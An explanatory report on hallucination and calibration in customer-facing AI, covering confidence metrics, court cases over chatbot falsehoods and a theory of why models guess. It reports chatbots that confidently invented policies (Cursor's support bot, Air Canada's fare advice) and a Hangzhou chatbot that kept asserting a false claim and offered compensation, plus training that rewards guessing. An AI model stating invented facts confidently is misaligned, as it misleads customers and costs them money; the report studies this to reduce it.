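# Training Customer-Facing AI to Express Uncertainty and Avoid False Answers

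## False answers, confidence and abstention: the basic ideas

A language model is a program that writes text one token (roughly a word or part of a word) at a time, using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Companies, clinics and public bodies use these models in chat windows to answer questions about refunds, contracts and symptoms. Some of the answers are false, and a false answer usually reads as smoothly as a true one. False answers can also cost a company money. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

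No training method makes a model right every time. Researchers therefore also try to get models to indicate when an answer is uncertain, or to decline to answer. Judging whether a method achieves this requires a few terms and some simple arithmetic.

### What counts as a hallucination

These false replies are usually called hallucinations. A hallucination is a plausible statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or not supported by its source documents. Plausibility matters because a garbled sentence is also an error but doesn't mislead anyone. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats hallucinations as a special case of the errors that language models produce.

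Suppose a customer writes that she bought headphones on 3 March and asks whether she can still return them. The assistant's input includes the shop's policy page, which allows returns within 30 days. The assistant can make three kinds of error, which *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) calls fact-conflicting, context-conflicting and input-conflicting. A fact-conflicting answer contradicts the world, for example by citing a consumer law that does not exist. A context-conflicting answer contradicts the policy page, for example by promising 45 days. An input-conflicting answer contradicts the customer's own message, for example by counting from 13 March. Models do make errors of this last kind. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time, although there is only one.

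Anyone can catch the 45 days by comparing the answer with the policy page, but catching the invented law takes knowledge from outside the conversation. An answer can also pass one check and fail the other. If the shop changed its policy last week and nobody updated the page, an assistant that repeats the page matches its source but gives a false answer. Conversely, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, classes content that goes beyond the supplied material as "context fabrication", but such content may be true.

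### How an answer takes shape

The developer, the company that trains the model, starts with pretraining. It exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The result is a "base model", which can plausibly continue almost any text. It is trained to match the text in its examples, whether or not that text is true.

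Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. One part is further training on chosen examples. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores reflect what human raters prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR, for a version in which an automatic checker gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise.

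*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies only where outputs can be verified objectively, as in mathematics and programming. Many customer questions don't meet that condition. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that RLVR also encourages guessing, because it gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" the same reward as a mistake.

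The deployer is the company that puts the model in front of customers. (A developer can be its own deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.) The deployer writes standing instructions, which go into the model's input ahead of the customer's question. How much weight the model gives them depends on how the developer trained it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the deployer's instructions, then the user's. It calls the deployer the "developer". "Guidelines" rank last. They are defaults that deployers and users can override even without mentioning them, and the rule about expressing uncertainty is one of them. A shop that tells its assistant always to sound assured may therefore be overriding a rule it needs. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 revision of the *Model Spec* that clarified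 how assistants should handle false premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

Many deployers also add retrieval, in which software searches the company's documents for passages that match the question and adds them to the model's input before the model replies. Retrieval does not change the model's training. If the search returns the wrong page, the model can accurately summarize irrelevant information.

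The developer alone controls pretraining and does most of the post-training, though a deployer can sometimes train a model further on its own examples. The deployer controls the instructions, retrieval and the rules for handoff (passing a question to a human). Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for companies that build on its Claude models, lists what they can do without any training: explicitly allow the model to admit that it doesn't know, restrict it to the supplied documents, have it copy out relevant quotations before answering, and make it retract any claim it can't support with a quotation. The guide states that permission to admit uncertainty "can drastically reduce false information" but gives no measurements.

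### Ways to show doubt

An assistant can show how confident it is by attaching a number to its answer ("80% sure"), by hedging with words such as "I think" or "probably", or by abstaining, which means declining to answer. A fourth signal, which customers never see, is the probability of the whole answer, calculated by multiplying the probabilities the model computes for each token. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that these signals are not interchangeable, and that a model can be reliable on one and unreliable on another.

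OpenAI asks its models to hedge in ordinary conversational language and to avoid percentages unless someone requests them. It ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. The order is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. When a model should abstain depends on that difference, which is larger for a question about a drug dose than for one about a late parcel.

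*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) shows how badly the signals can disagree. The experiment elicited confidence from five small models in the Qwen2.5 family in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, minus 2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If the formats measured the same underlying confidence, they would rank the questions in much the same order. The correlation between rankings (1 for identical order, 0 for no relation) was 0.13 for the number and the label, 0.25 for the label and the choice to answer or pass, and slightly negative for the number and that choice.

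Nearly nine in ten of the numbers were 90 or higher. Under that scoring, answering has a higher expected score than declining whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, yet the model declined to answer in 27% of those cases. These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the exact figures may not carry over, but a deployer has good reason to test the signal its customers will see.

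### Ten answers, scored

Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its answer being correct. It is calibrated if it matches how often the model's answers are correct. For example, if a shop's assistant is calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 15 points |
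| 80% | 2 | 2 | 100% | 20 points |
| 60% | 4 | 1 | 25% | 35 points |

Six of the ten answers are right, so accuracy is 60%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by each group's share of the answers. It is zero when confidence matches accuracy in every group. Here it is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.24.

ECE depends on how the evaluator draws the groups. Put the 80% and 90% answers together, as an evaluator with wider groups would, and the six of them have an average confidence of 86.7% and an accuracy of 83.3%. Overconfidence in one group now cancels underconfidence in the other, and the ECE drops to 0.16 although not one answer has changed. (With ten answers the whole exercise is also at the mercy of luck. Real evaluations use hundreds or thousands.)

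The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), calculated without grouping the answers. A right answer adds 0.01 to the total at 90% confidence, 0.04 at 80% and 0.16 at 60%, while a wrong answer adds 0.36 at 60% and 0.81 at 90%. The total for the ten answers is 2.16, so the score is 0.216, where lower is better. The one wrong answer at 90% accounts for more than a third of the total.

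Squaring the distance also ensures that the honest probability gets the best expected score. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, while stating 90% gives 0.33. In general, with a true chance p and a stated confidence q, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. A scoring rule with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. Without squaring, stating 60% would give an expected penalty of 0.48 and stating 100% only 0.40, so the rule would reward overconfidence. This matters when a developer uses the score as a training reward.

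AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as the chance of winning a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A coin flip gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies that ties count as half a win. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs, and if the wins and half-wins add up to 18, the AUROC is 18/24, or 0.75.

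If the shop withholds every answer with a confidence below 70%, four of the ten questions go unanswered or go to a human. Coverage, the share of questions that the system answers, falls from 100% to 60%. Accuracy on the remaining six rises from 60% to 83%, because the cut-off removes three wrong answers and only one right one. A stricter cut-off of 85% would leave four answers and lower accuracy to 75%, because one of the most confident answers is wrong. Some researchers instead fix the coverage in advance and report the error among the answers that remain. *ChainUQ* (2026), for example, keeps the most confident 90% of answers.

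Abstention also makes "hallucination rate" ambiguous. After the 70% cut-off, the assistant gives one false answer, which is 10% of the questions, 17% of the answers given, and 20% of the questions it did not answer correctly. All three are legitimate rates, but comparing two companies' rates would be meaningless if they used different denominators.

### Calibrated and useless

Suppose the same assistant instead gives all ten answers a confidence of 60%. Six of the ten are right, so its ECE falls from 0.24 to zero. But its confidence no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AUROC falls to 0.5, and the 70% cut-off would make the assistant decline all ten questions. The Brier score reflects this loss and worsens from 0.216 to 0.24.

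Calibration and discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, are separate needs. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each, half of them right on average. An estimator that always reported 50% confidence got an ECE of 0.00, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50, so it was perfectly calibrated but no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. An assistant can also discriminate perfectly and be badly calibrated. If it puts 99% on every right answer and 95% on every wrong one, its AUROC is perfect, and a deployer who discovered this could filter out every mistake with a cut-off at 97%. But those scores would still mislead a customer who reads "95% sure" above a false answer.

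Real models show the same split. Ghosh and colleagues compared two confidence signals on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. One was the verbal label, converted to a probability, and the other was agreement, measured by how many of ten sampled answers to the same question matched. The verbal signal had the better ECE, 0.037 against 0.070, but only because it stayed close to the average success rate, like a weather forecaster who predicts the usual chance of rain every day. Agreement had twice the "resolution", a measure of how far accuracy differs between the confidence groups, and the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. Choosing by ECE alone would have meant using the worse signal to decide which answers to withhold.

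Models also tend to state high confidence by default. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per training question from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and they were also concentrated at the high end when the answers were wrong. A 50% confidence cut-off would hardly ever trigger on such a model.

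Post-training seems to be part of the cause. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that later training worsens their calibration even as it improves accuracy, though the main evidence they cite is OpenAI's report on GPT-4, a model from 2023. They found no calibration scores in the public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, although those reports contain dozens of benchmark results. A deployer who wants to set a cut-off like the shop's 70% will usually have to measure the model's calibration on the deployer's own questions first.

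## The Air Canada chatbot and who answers for false statements

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver, and its chatbot explained how to get a reduced bereavement fare. The explanation was wrong, the airline refused the refund, and Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Lawyers as far away as South Africa now cite the tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

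### The bereavement fare

The chatbot correctly stated that Air Canada offers reduced fares after a death in the immediate family. It then falsely stated that people who "have already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue by filling in a refund form. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's page, which ruled out applications after travel.

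Moffatt bought the outbound flight that day for 794.98 Canadian dollars and the return five days later for $845.38. Moffatt also phoned the airline on 11 November, and an employee estimated the bereavement fare at about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned whether a passenger could apply afterwards. Moffatt applied on 17 November, and months of emails followed. In February 2023 an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed to the link. The employee said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still didn't pay.

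The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers concluded that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The "separate entity" description is his reading of the airline's argument, though press accounts often present it as the airline's own words. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether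 it appears on a fixed page or comes from a chatbot.

The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was available on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of a website against another. Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but this defence failed because the airline never produced the relevant text. The case therefore did not settle whether a well-drafted contract term could have protected the airline.

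Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, the gap between what Moffatt paid and what the two flights would have cost at the bereavement rate. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. (The decision's own line items in fact give damages of $670.88. Two slips of $10 in the addition both went against Moffatt.)

Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of program gave the answer. The chat took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the program may have been a scripted bot and not a language model. The tribunal's reasoning would apply equally to either. The decision is a weak precedent, though. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, note that it does not bind South African courts and that no reported case there has tested the point, although they expect judges to find the reasoning persuasive.

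### A login policy that never existed

Air Canada had a page that stated its policy correctly. In April 2025, the support assistant for Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, invented a policy that no page described.

Some programmers found that logging in to Cursor on one computer logged them out on another. One of them emailed Cursor's support address and soon got a reply from "Sam" saying that Cursor was designed for one device per subscription "as a core security feature". CCStartup's *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025) describes the reply's tone as definitive and official, and the user did not suspect that Sam was a program. The user posted about it on Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Other readers took the post as confirmation of a real change, and Fortune reported a wave of cancellations.

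A Cursor employee replied on Reddit about three hours after the complaint appeared there, according to dev.ua, saying that the company had no such policy and that the earlier reply came from an AI support bot. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologized. The logouts were real, but Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* attributes them to a bug in how the software managed sessions. Truell also wrote that Cursor now labels AI responses in its email support as such.

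The bot had given a plausible reason for a real symptom. Its answer was harder to doubt than a random error because it fitted what the customer was seeing on the screen.

In both incidents the customer had only the text, and a false policy reads just like a true one. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) makes a similar point, that invented policies carry the same authority for customers as real ones when they arrive through a company's own support channel. In Moffatt's chat, the true sentence and the false one appeared in the same reply, in the same helpful tone. The false one was more detailed, with a deadline and a form. People tend to take detail as a sign of knowledge, since an employee who didn't know the refund rule would probably hesitate or look it up. A chatbot often answers without any sign of doubt. Software that compares replies with the company's documents might have caught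 the Air Canada answer, but the customer had no such tool.

### When the model's owner is the defendant

Air Canada and Cursor misinformed customers about their own rules. The later court rulings concern companies that offer general-purpose chatbots or AI search, and in most of them the plaintiff is someone the system made a false statement about.

Mark Walters, an American radio host and gun-rights advocate, sued OpenAI in Georgia. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, ChatGPT accurately summarized passages that Riehl pasted in from the complaint. When he gave it only a link, it eventually made up a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzlement. Riehl found within 90 minutes that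 this was false and never published it.

Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on 19 May 2025, on three independent grounds. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes the order at length. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who knew that ChatGPT makes things up and had seen repeated disclaimers, would not have taken the output as fact without checking it. Second, Walters had not shown fault. He offered no evidence of what precautions a reasonable publisher would have taken, and he did not rebut an expert who called OpenAI's efforts against such errors industry-leading. The judge held that releasing a product known to err sometimes was not in itself negligent, because otherwise no amount of care could protect a developer. Third, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. *AI one year on* (Tedone, 2026),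 a lawyer's review of the case, mentions no appeal.

In June 2025, a user in China named Liang asked a chatbot about a university. The chatbot invented a campus and, Sixth Tone reported, kept asserting that it existed after Liang challenged it. It also promised 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) in compensation if it was wrong and suggested that Liang sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost. Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* reports that the court found the chatbot's promise did not bind the provider, because an AI system is not a legal person. The court also treated the chatbot as a service, so the provider was liable only if it was at fault, whereas the maker of a defective product can be liable without fault. It found that the provider was not at fault, given its warnings and its safeguards against hallucination, and that Liang had shown no actual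 harm. Lawyers' accounts date the judgment to either December 2025 or January 2026. It is final because neither side appealed, as the law firm Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* confirms.

By contrast, the Regional Court of Munich ruled against Google on 28 May 2026. The plaintiffs were a publishing house and its subsidiary. When a user typed the publisher's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". Anyone who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview, the generated summary that Google places above its search results. In January 2026 these summaries began with "Yes" and linked the publisher to scams and subscription traps. The first source they cited was a law firm's warning about a different business and did not mention the plaintiffs.

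According to LG München I (2026), the publishers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they used. A similar overview appeared on 10 February, and Google asked for more information on 24 February. Later overviews no longer made the accusation and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

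Under German case law, a search engine that merely lists other people's pages has to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. Google claimed this protection, but the court refused it because the overview was Google's own content. The overview evaluated the results in its own words, arranged them under its own headings, and linked the publisher to another company although none of the cited pages did. The court treated Google as a "direct disturber", a party whose own conduct causes the infringement and who must stop it regardless of fault. The judges left open whether a duty to check might arise only after a complaint, since Google had received one and still had not compared the overview with its sources. They also did not accept that correcting the overviews settled the matter, because the algorithm might produce the old text again.

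This was an interim injunction, backed by fines of up to €250,000 per breach, and it awarded no damages. Google was preparing an appeal in mid-June (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*), but no appeal ruling had appeared by early December.

A second German case shows how much the first ruling depended on content that Google's system had added. On 1 June 2026, a Berlin court rejected a perfume maker's trademark claim over AI Overviews that pointed shoppers to cheaper "scent twins". SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two cases, explains that the Berlin overviews stayed close to the search results and backed each statement with a link. The trademark claim also depended on a different legal question, whether Google had used the brand to promote its own goods, so the rulings do not directly conflict.

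American law is also less settled than *Walters* alone would suggest. Claims Journal reported in *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) that Google lost its bid in July 2026 to end a defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false AI statements. The ruling lets the case go ahead but does not decide who is right.

### What a general disclaimer is worth

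Most chatbots carry a standing notice that they can make mistakes. Companies have relied on these notices, or on customers' ability to check the answers, with mixed results.

| Case | What the company relied on | How the court treated it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | A link to the correct page | Customers need not check one part of a website against another | Air Canada pays $812.02 |
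| *Walters* | Repeated disclaimers and the reader's own experience | A reader in that position would not take the output as fact | OpenAI wins |
| Hangzhou | A user agreement and accuracy warnings | Part of the reasonable care the provider had taken | Provider wins |
| Munich | Links, and users' knowledge that AI makes mistakes | The chance to check does not excuse the statement | Injunction against Google |

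The differences come partly from the legal question. In Georgia the disclaimers helped to show how a particular reader understood the text. In Hangzhou they counted as evidence of care, alongside what Song and Wang describe as technical measures in common use across the industry. In Munich care was not the issue, and the judges looked at what the overview conveyed by itself. They compared its users to people who read only the front page of a newspaper: a publisher is liable for a self-contained headline even if the article inside corrects it. Google's lawyers argued that users know not to trust AI output blindly. The judges answered that the overview contained no hint of unreliability, and that it would lose much of its usefulness if everyone had to check every link anyway. Google repeated its argument after the ruling, telling the press that people can "dig deeper and verify", as The Decoder's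 *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) noted. (The same feature answers health questions, where a reader who doesn't dig deeper risks more than a wrong impression of a publisher.)

The Munich judges' point about usefulness seems right, and it applies even more to customer service than to search. A shop installs an assistant so that customers can act on its answers without phoning anyone. A warning to verify everything defeats that purpose, and most people will ignore it.

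Walters made a different argument against disclaimers in a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. He compared OpenAI to a neighborhood gossip who passes on a story after admitting that it may not be true. If "a liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" were enough, he argued, libel law would be very different. He lost, but the facts were very unfavorable to him, since the only reader was skeptical and knew the subject, and there was no damage. Goldman remarks that if OpenAI's disclaimers do defeat defamation claims, this type of lawsuit is pointless. Tedone doubts that disclaimers will carry as much weight as people come to trust AI more.

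None of this would help a company in Air Canada's position much. *Moffatt* mentions no notice that the chatbot might be wrong, so the tribunal never had to weigh one. Hangzhou is the closest case in which a user was misled and a notice helped the provider, but Liang asked a general chatbot about a campus the provider didn't run, and lost nothing as a result. A customer who asks an airline about its own refunds has better reason to rely on the answer.

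### Analysis: would a warning on the answer itself have helped?

A company can put a notice at the bottom of the chat window that applies equally to every reply, or have the chatbot add a warning to a particular answer, such as "I can't confirm that you can claim this after you travel, so please ask an agent before booking". No court has compared the two, so what follows is inference from the courts' reasoning.

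In *Moffatt*, such a warning would probably have changed the outcome and might have prevented the dispute. Rivers found the reliance reasonable because nothing indicated to Moffatt that one part of the site was accurate and another was not, which the warning would have made clear. Moffatt also spoke to an employee on the day of the first booking and could have asked about it then. The link in the actual reply did not work as a warning because it looked like further reading and gave no sign of a conflict.

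Cursor never faced a court over its bot, but the bot's false answer spread on Reddit. That would not have happened if the bot had replied, "I can't find a policy that explains this, so I'm passing it to a colleague." The label that Cursor adopted afterwards is more limited, because it identifies emails written by a program but not which of them customers should doubt.

A warning would probably not have been enough to protect the publishers in Munich, whereas showing no overview would have avoided the harm. The overviews were already hedged. One had a heading about the "alleged" scam, and the other opened by saying there were "indications" of scams, a claim the court banned along with the rest. Those words expressed doubt about the publisher rather than the overview's own reliability, so a plainer warning might have carried more weight, particularly as the judges noted that there was none.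 But even if a warning prompts some readers to check, a publisher cannot make its potential buyers do so, and some of the suspicion will remain.

*Walters* is the one case in which the answers themselves carried warnings. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), from the American think tank AEI, reports that ChatGPT had also responded that it could not open Riehl's link and had no data for the period. These warnings support the finding that Riehl could not reasonably have believed the summary, though OpenAI would still have won without them, on fault and on damages. The case also shows a weakness of such warnings, because ChatGPT went on to produce the invented summary when it would have been better to decline to answer.

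In the Hangzhou case, the provider won even though its chatbot repeated its claim and offered money instead of warning the user. The provider's general notice still counted in its favor. A case in which the user had suffered a real loss would test that reasoning harder.

To be useful, a specific warning has to be selective. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them false. If every answer carries a notice, the customer learns only that any given answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, which few people will act on. If the assistant instead puts a warning on 100 answers, including 40 of the false ones, an answer with a warning is wrong 40% of the time and an answer without one about 1% of the time. The customer then knows when to call the company. But this works only if the company's system has some usable signal of which answers are doubtful, and ten customers would still get a false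 answer with no warning.

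## The unknown birthday: why models guess

An assistant can flag its doubtful answers only if it behaves differently when it doesn't know something. In May 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and each gave a wrong title and a wrong year.

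Three of the four authors work at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, works at Georgia Tech. Their September 2025 paper gives one explanation for each stage of training. Pretraining produces a model that makes such errors even if every sentence in its training data is true. Post-training could teach the model to decline instead, but most tests that developers use to compare models give no points for "I don't know", while a guess might earn one. The first explanation is a theorem, while the second combines a very short proof with a less well-supported claim about how the industry behaves.

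### Sorting true statements from false ones

Any proof that base models make errors has to account for trivial exceptions. A program that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and neither does one that copies a random sentence from error-free training data. Both are useless as models of language, and the proof relies on a base model being better than they are.

The proof compares writing statements with checking them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training data and half of them picked at random from all the plausible falsehoods. The task of sorting this pile is what Kalai and colleagues call the "Is-It-Valid" problem. Any language model can serve as a sorter: look up the probability that the model gives each statement, and label the statement valid if the probability is above a fixed threshold. The theorem links the model's mistakes as a sorter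 to its mistakes as a writer:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

On the left, err is the probability that the model's output is false. On the right, err_iiv is the share of the pile that the model mislabels. V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones, with |V| and |E| their sizes. The threshold for calling a statement valid is 1/|E|. The last term, δ (delta), is the difference between the total probability of the statements above that threshold under the model and in the training data.

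Suppose a model must name a person's birthday but has never seen the date. There is one valid answer and there are 364 false ones. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, and so labels every date invalid. That is correct for the false half of the examples and wrong for the true half, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

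The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. Each false statement above it makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile, but the model produces it with probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes these falsehoods at least twice as often as it mislabels them. Below the threshold, the mislabeled statements are true ones to which the model assigned too little probability. If δ is small, the model has about as much probability below the threshold as the training data has. Only a little of that can be on true statements, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest must be on false ones.

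The bound is weak when there are few ways to be wrong. For a yes-or-no question, |V|/|E| is 1, which cancels the rest of the bound, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate version for multiple choice. They apply it to a trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. Such a model must continue "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" the same way, so it gets "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues attribute both this error and mistakes in counting letters to a poor model rather than a missing fact. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", whereas DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

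### Facts that appear only once

A better model can learn to count letters, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday, because birthdays follow no pattern. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the *singleton rate*, which is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples.

In a collection of 1,000 mentions of people's birthdays, Einstein's might appear dozens of times, while 200 of the mentions might concern people who appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. That is a singleton rate of 20%. So many one-off names indicate that the collection is missing other obscure people. According to an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of one-offs in a sample is approximately the chance that the next item will be new to the sample. About 20% of further birthday mentions will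 therefore concern people missing from the collection. A model trained on the collection can only guess their birthdays, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Its overall error rate on birthdays is then about 20%.

The one-off birthdays matter because they indicate how many birthdays the model has never seen. The model may remember the one-offs themselves perfectly well.

The full theorem subtracts some corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

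err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any of the questions (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. For N = 1,000 the third term is larger than 2, so the formula guarantees nothing, and the 20% in the example is only an estimate. For N = 100 million and a δ of zero, a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least 18%. Kalai and colleagues also construct a model whose error rate is hardly above the singleton rate, so the bound can't be raised by much.

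The theorem assumes the answers are random and unrelated to each other. Many facts customers ask about are less arbitrary. A model that has never seen a particular shop's return policy can guess 30 days from the policies of other shops, and it will often be right. Its error rate will be lower than for birthdays, but its wrong guesses will be harder to notice.

### Why a model that abstains escapes the bound

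The bound is informative only if δ is small. Pretraining tends to make it small by reducing a penalty called cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives a low probability to text that occurs. If δ is not zero, the model gives the statements above the threshold, taken together, too much or too little probability. Scaling all their probabilities up or down together would then reduce the penalty. A model that pretraining has fitted well should have little room for this improvement, so its δ should be small.

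Suppose a model answers every birthday question with "I don't know", and we count that as a valid answer. The training data in the birthday example always give a date, so the model puts all of its probability on a reply that never occurs there. δ is therefore 1, the right-hand side of the inequality drops just below zero, and the theorem no longer rules out an error rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues describe a less extreme system, which answers what it can from a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it imitates its training text badly, and δ measures one aspect of that.

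Kalai and colleagues dispute the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. They argue that hallucinations are inevitable for a base model that has picked up the habit of giving an answer from its training data, but that a developer can train that habit away. Speaking for the group in a talk, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero.

"Calibration" has an unusual meaning in this argument. When Kalai and colleagues write that a model that never errs can't be calibrated, they mean that its δ must be large, not that an assistant which says "60% sure" and is right 60% of the time must also state falsehoods as facts. Their condition is also very weak, since a model that gives every possible statement the same probability has a δ of zero even though its probabilities don't distinguish true statements from false ones.

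### What post-training did to GPT-4

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) contains the best-known evidence on calibration before and after post-training. OpenAI tested the model on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It grouped the probabilities that the model gave to options A, B, C and D and plotted each group against its accuracy. For the base model, the points lay close to the diagonal, where probability equals accuracy. After post-training, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback, they lay much further from it.

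The model was no less capable after post-training. It did about as well as before on multiple-choice exams and much better on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Post-training therefore removed some false answers but made the model's probabilities less useful for spotting those that remained. However, a plot of four-option questions is weak evidence of how a current assistant phrases its doubts.

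The more recent *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) helps identify which part of post-training harms calibration. It compares three versions of one small model, Mistral-7B: the base model, a version further trained on example answers, and a version that also went through direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The first two were better calibrated, and the third was significantly miscalibrated. Pretraining and training on example answers both use a loss that, like the Brier score, is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often its answers are right, but preference optimization does not. The result fits the theory that calibration comes from the pretraining objective and fades when a developer switches to a different one, though the experiment covers only one model family, at seven billion parameters.

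Reinforcement learning may distort a model's probabilities without destroying the information in them. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. Models trained with reinforcement learning looked miscalibrated, but adjusting the temperature, a single number that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme, largely corrected this on several tests.

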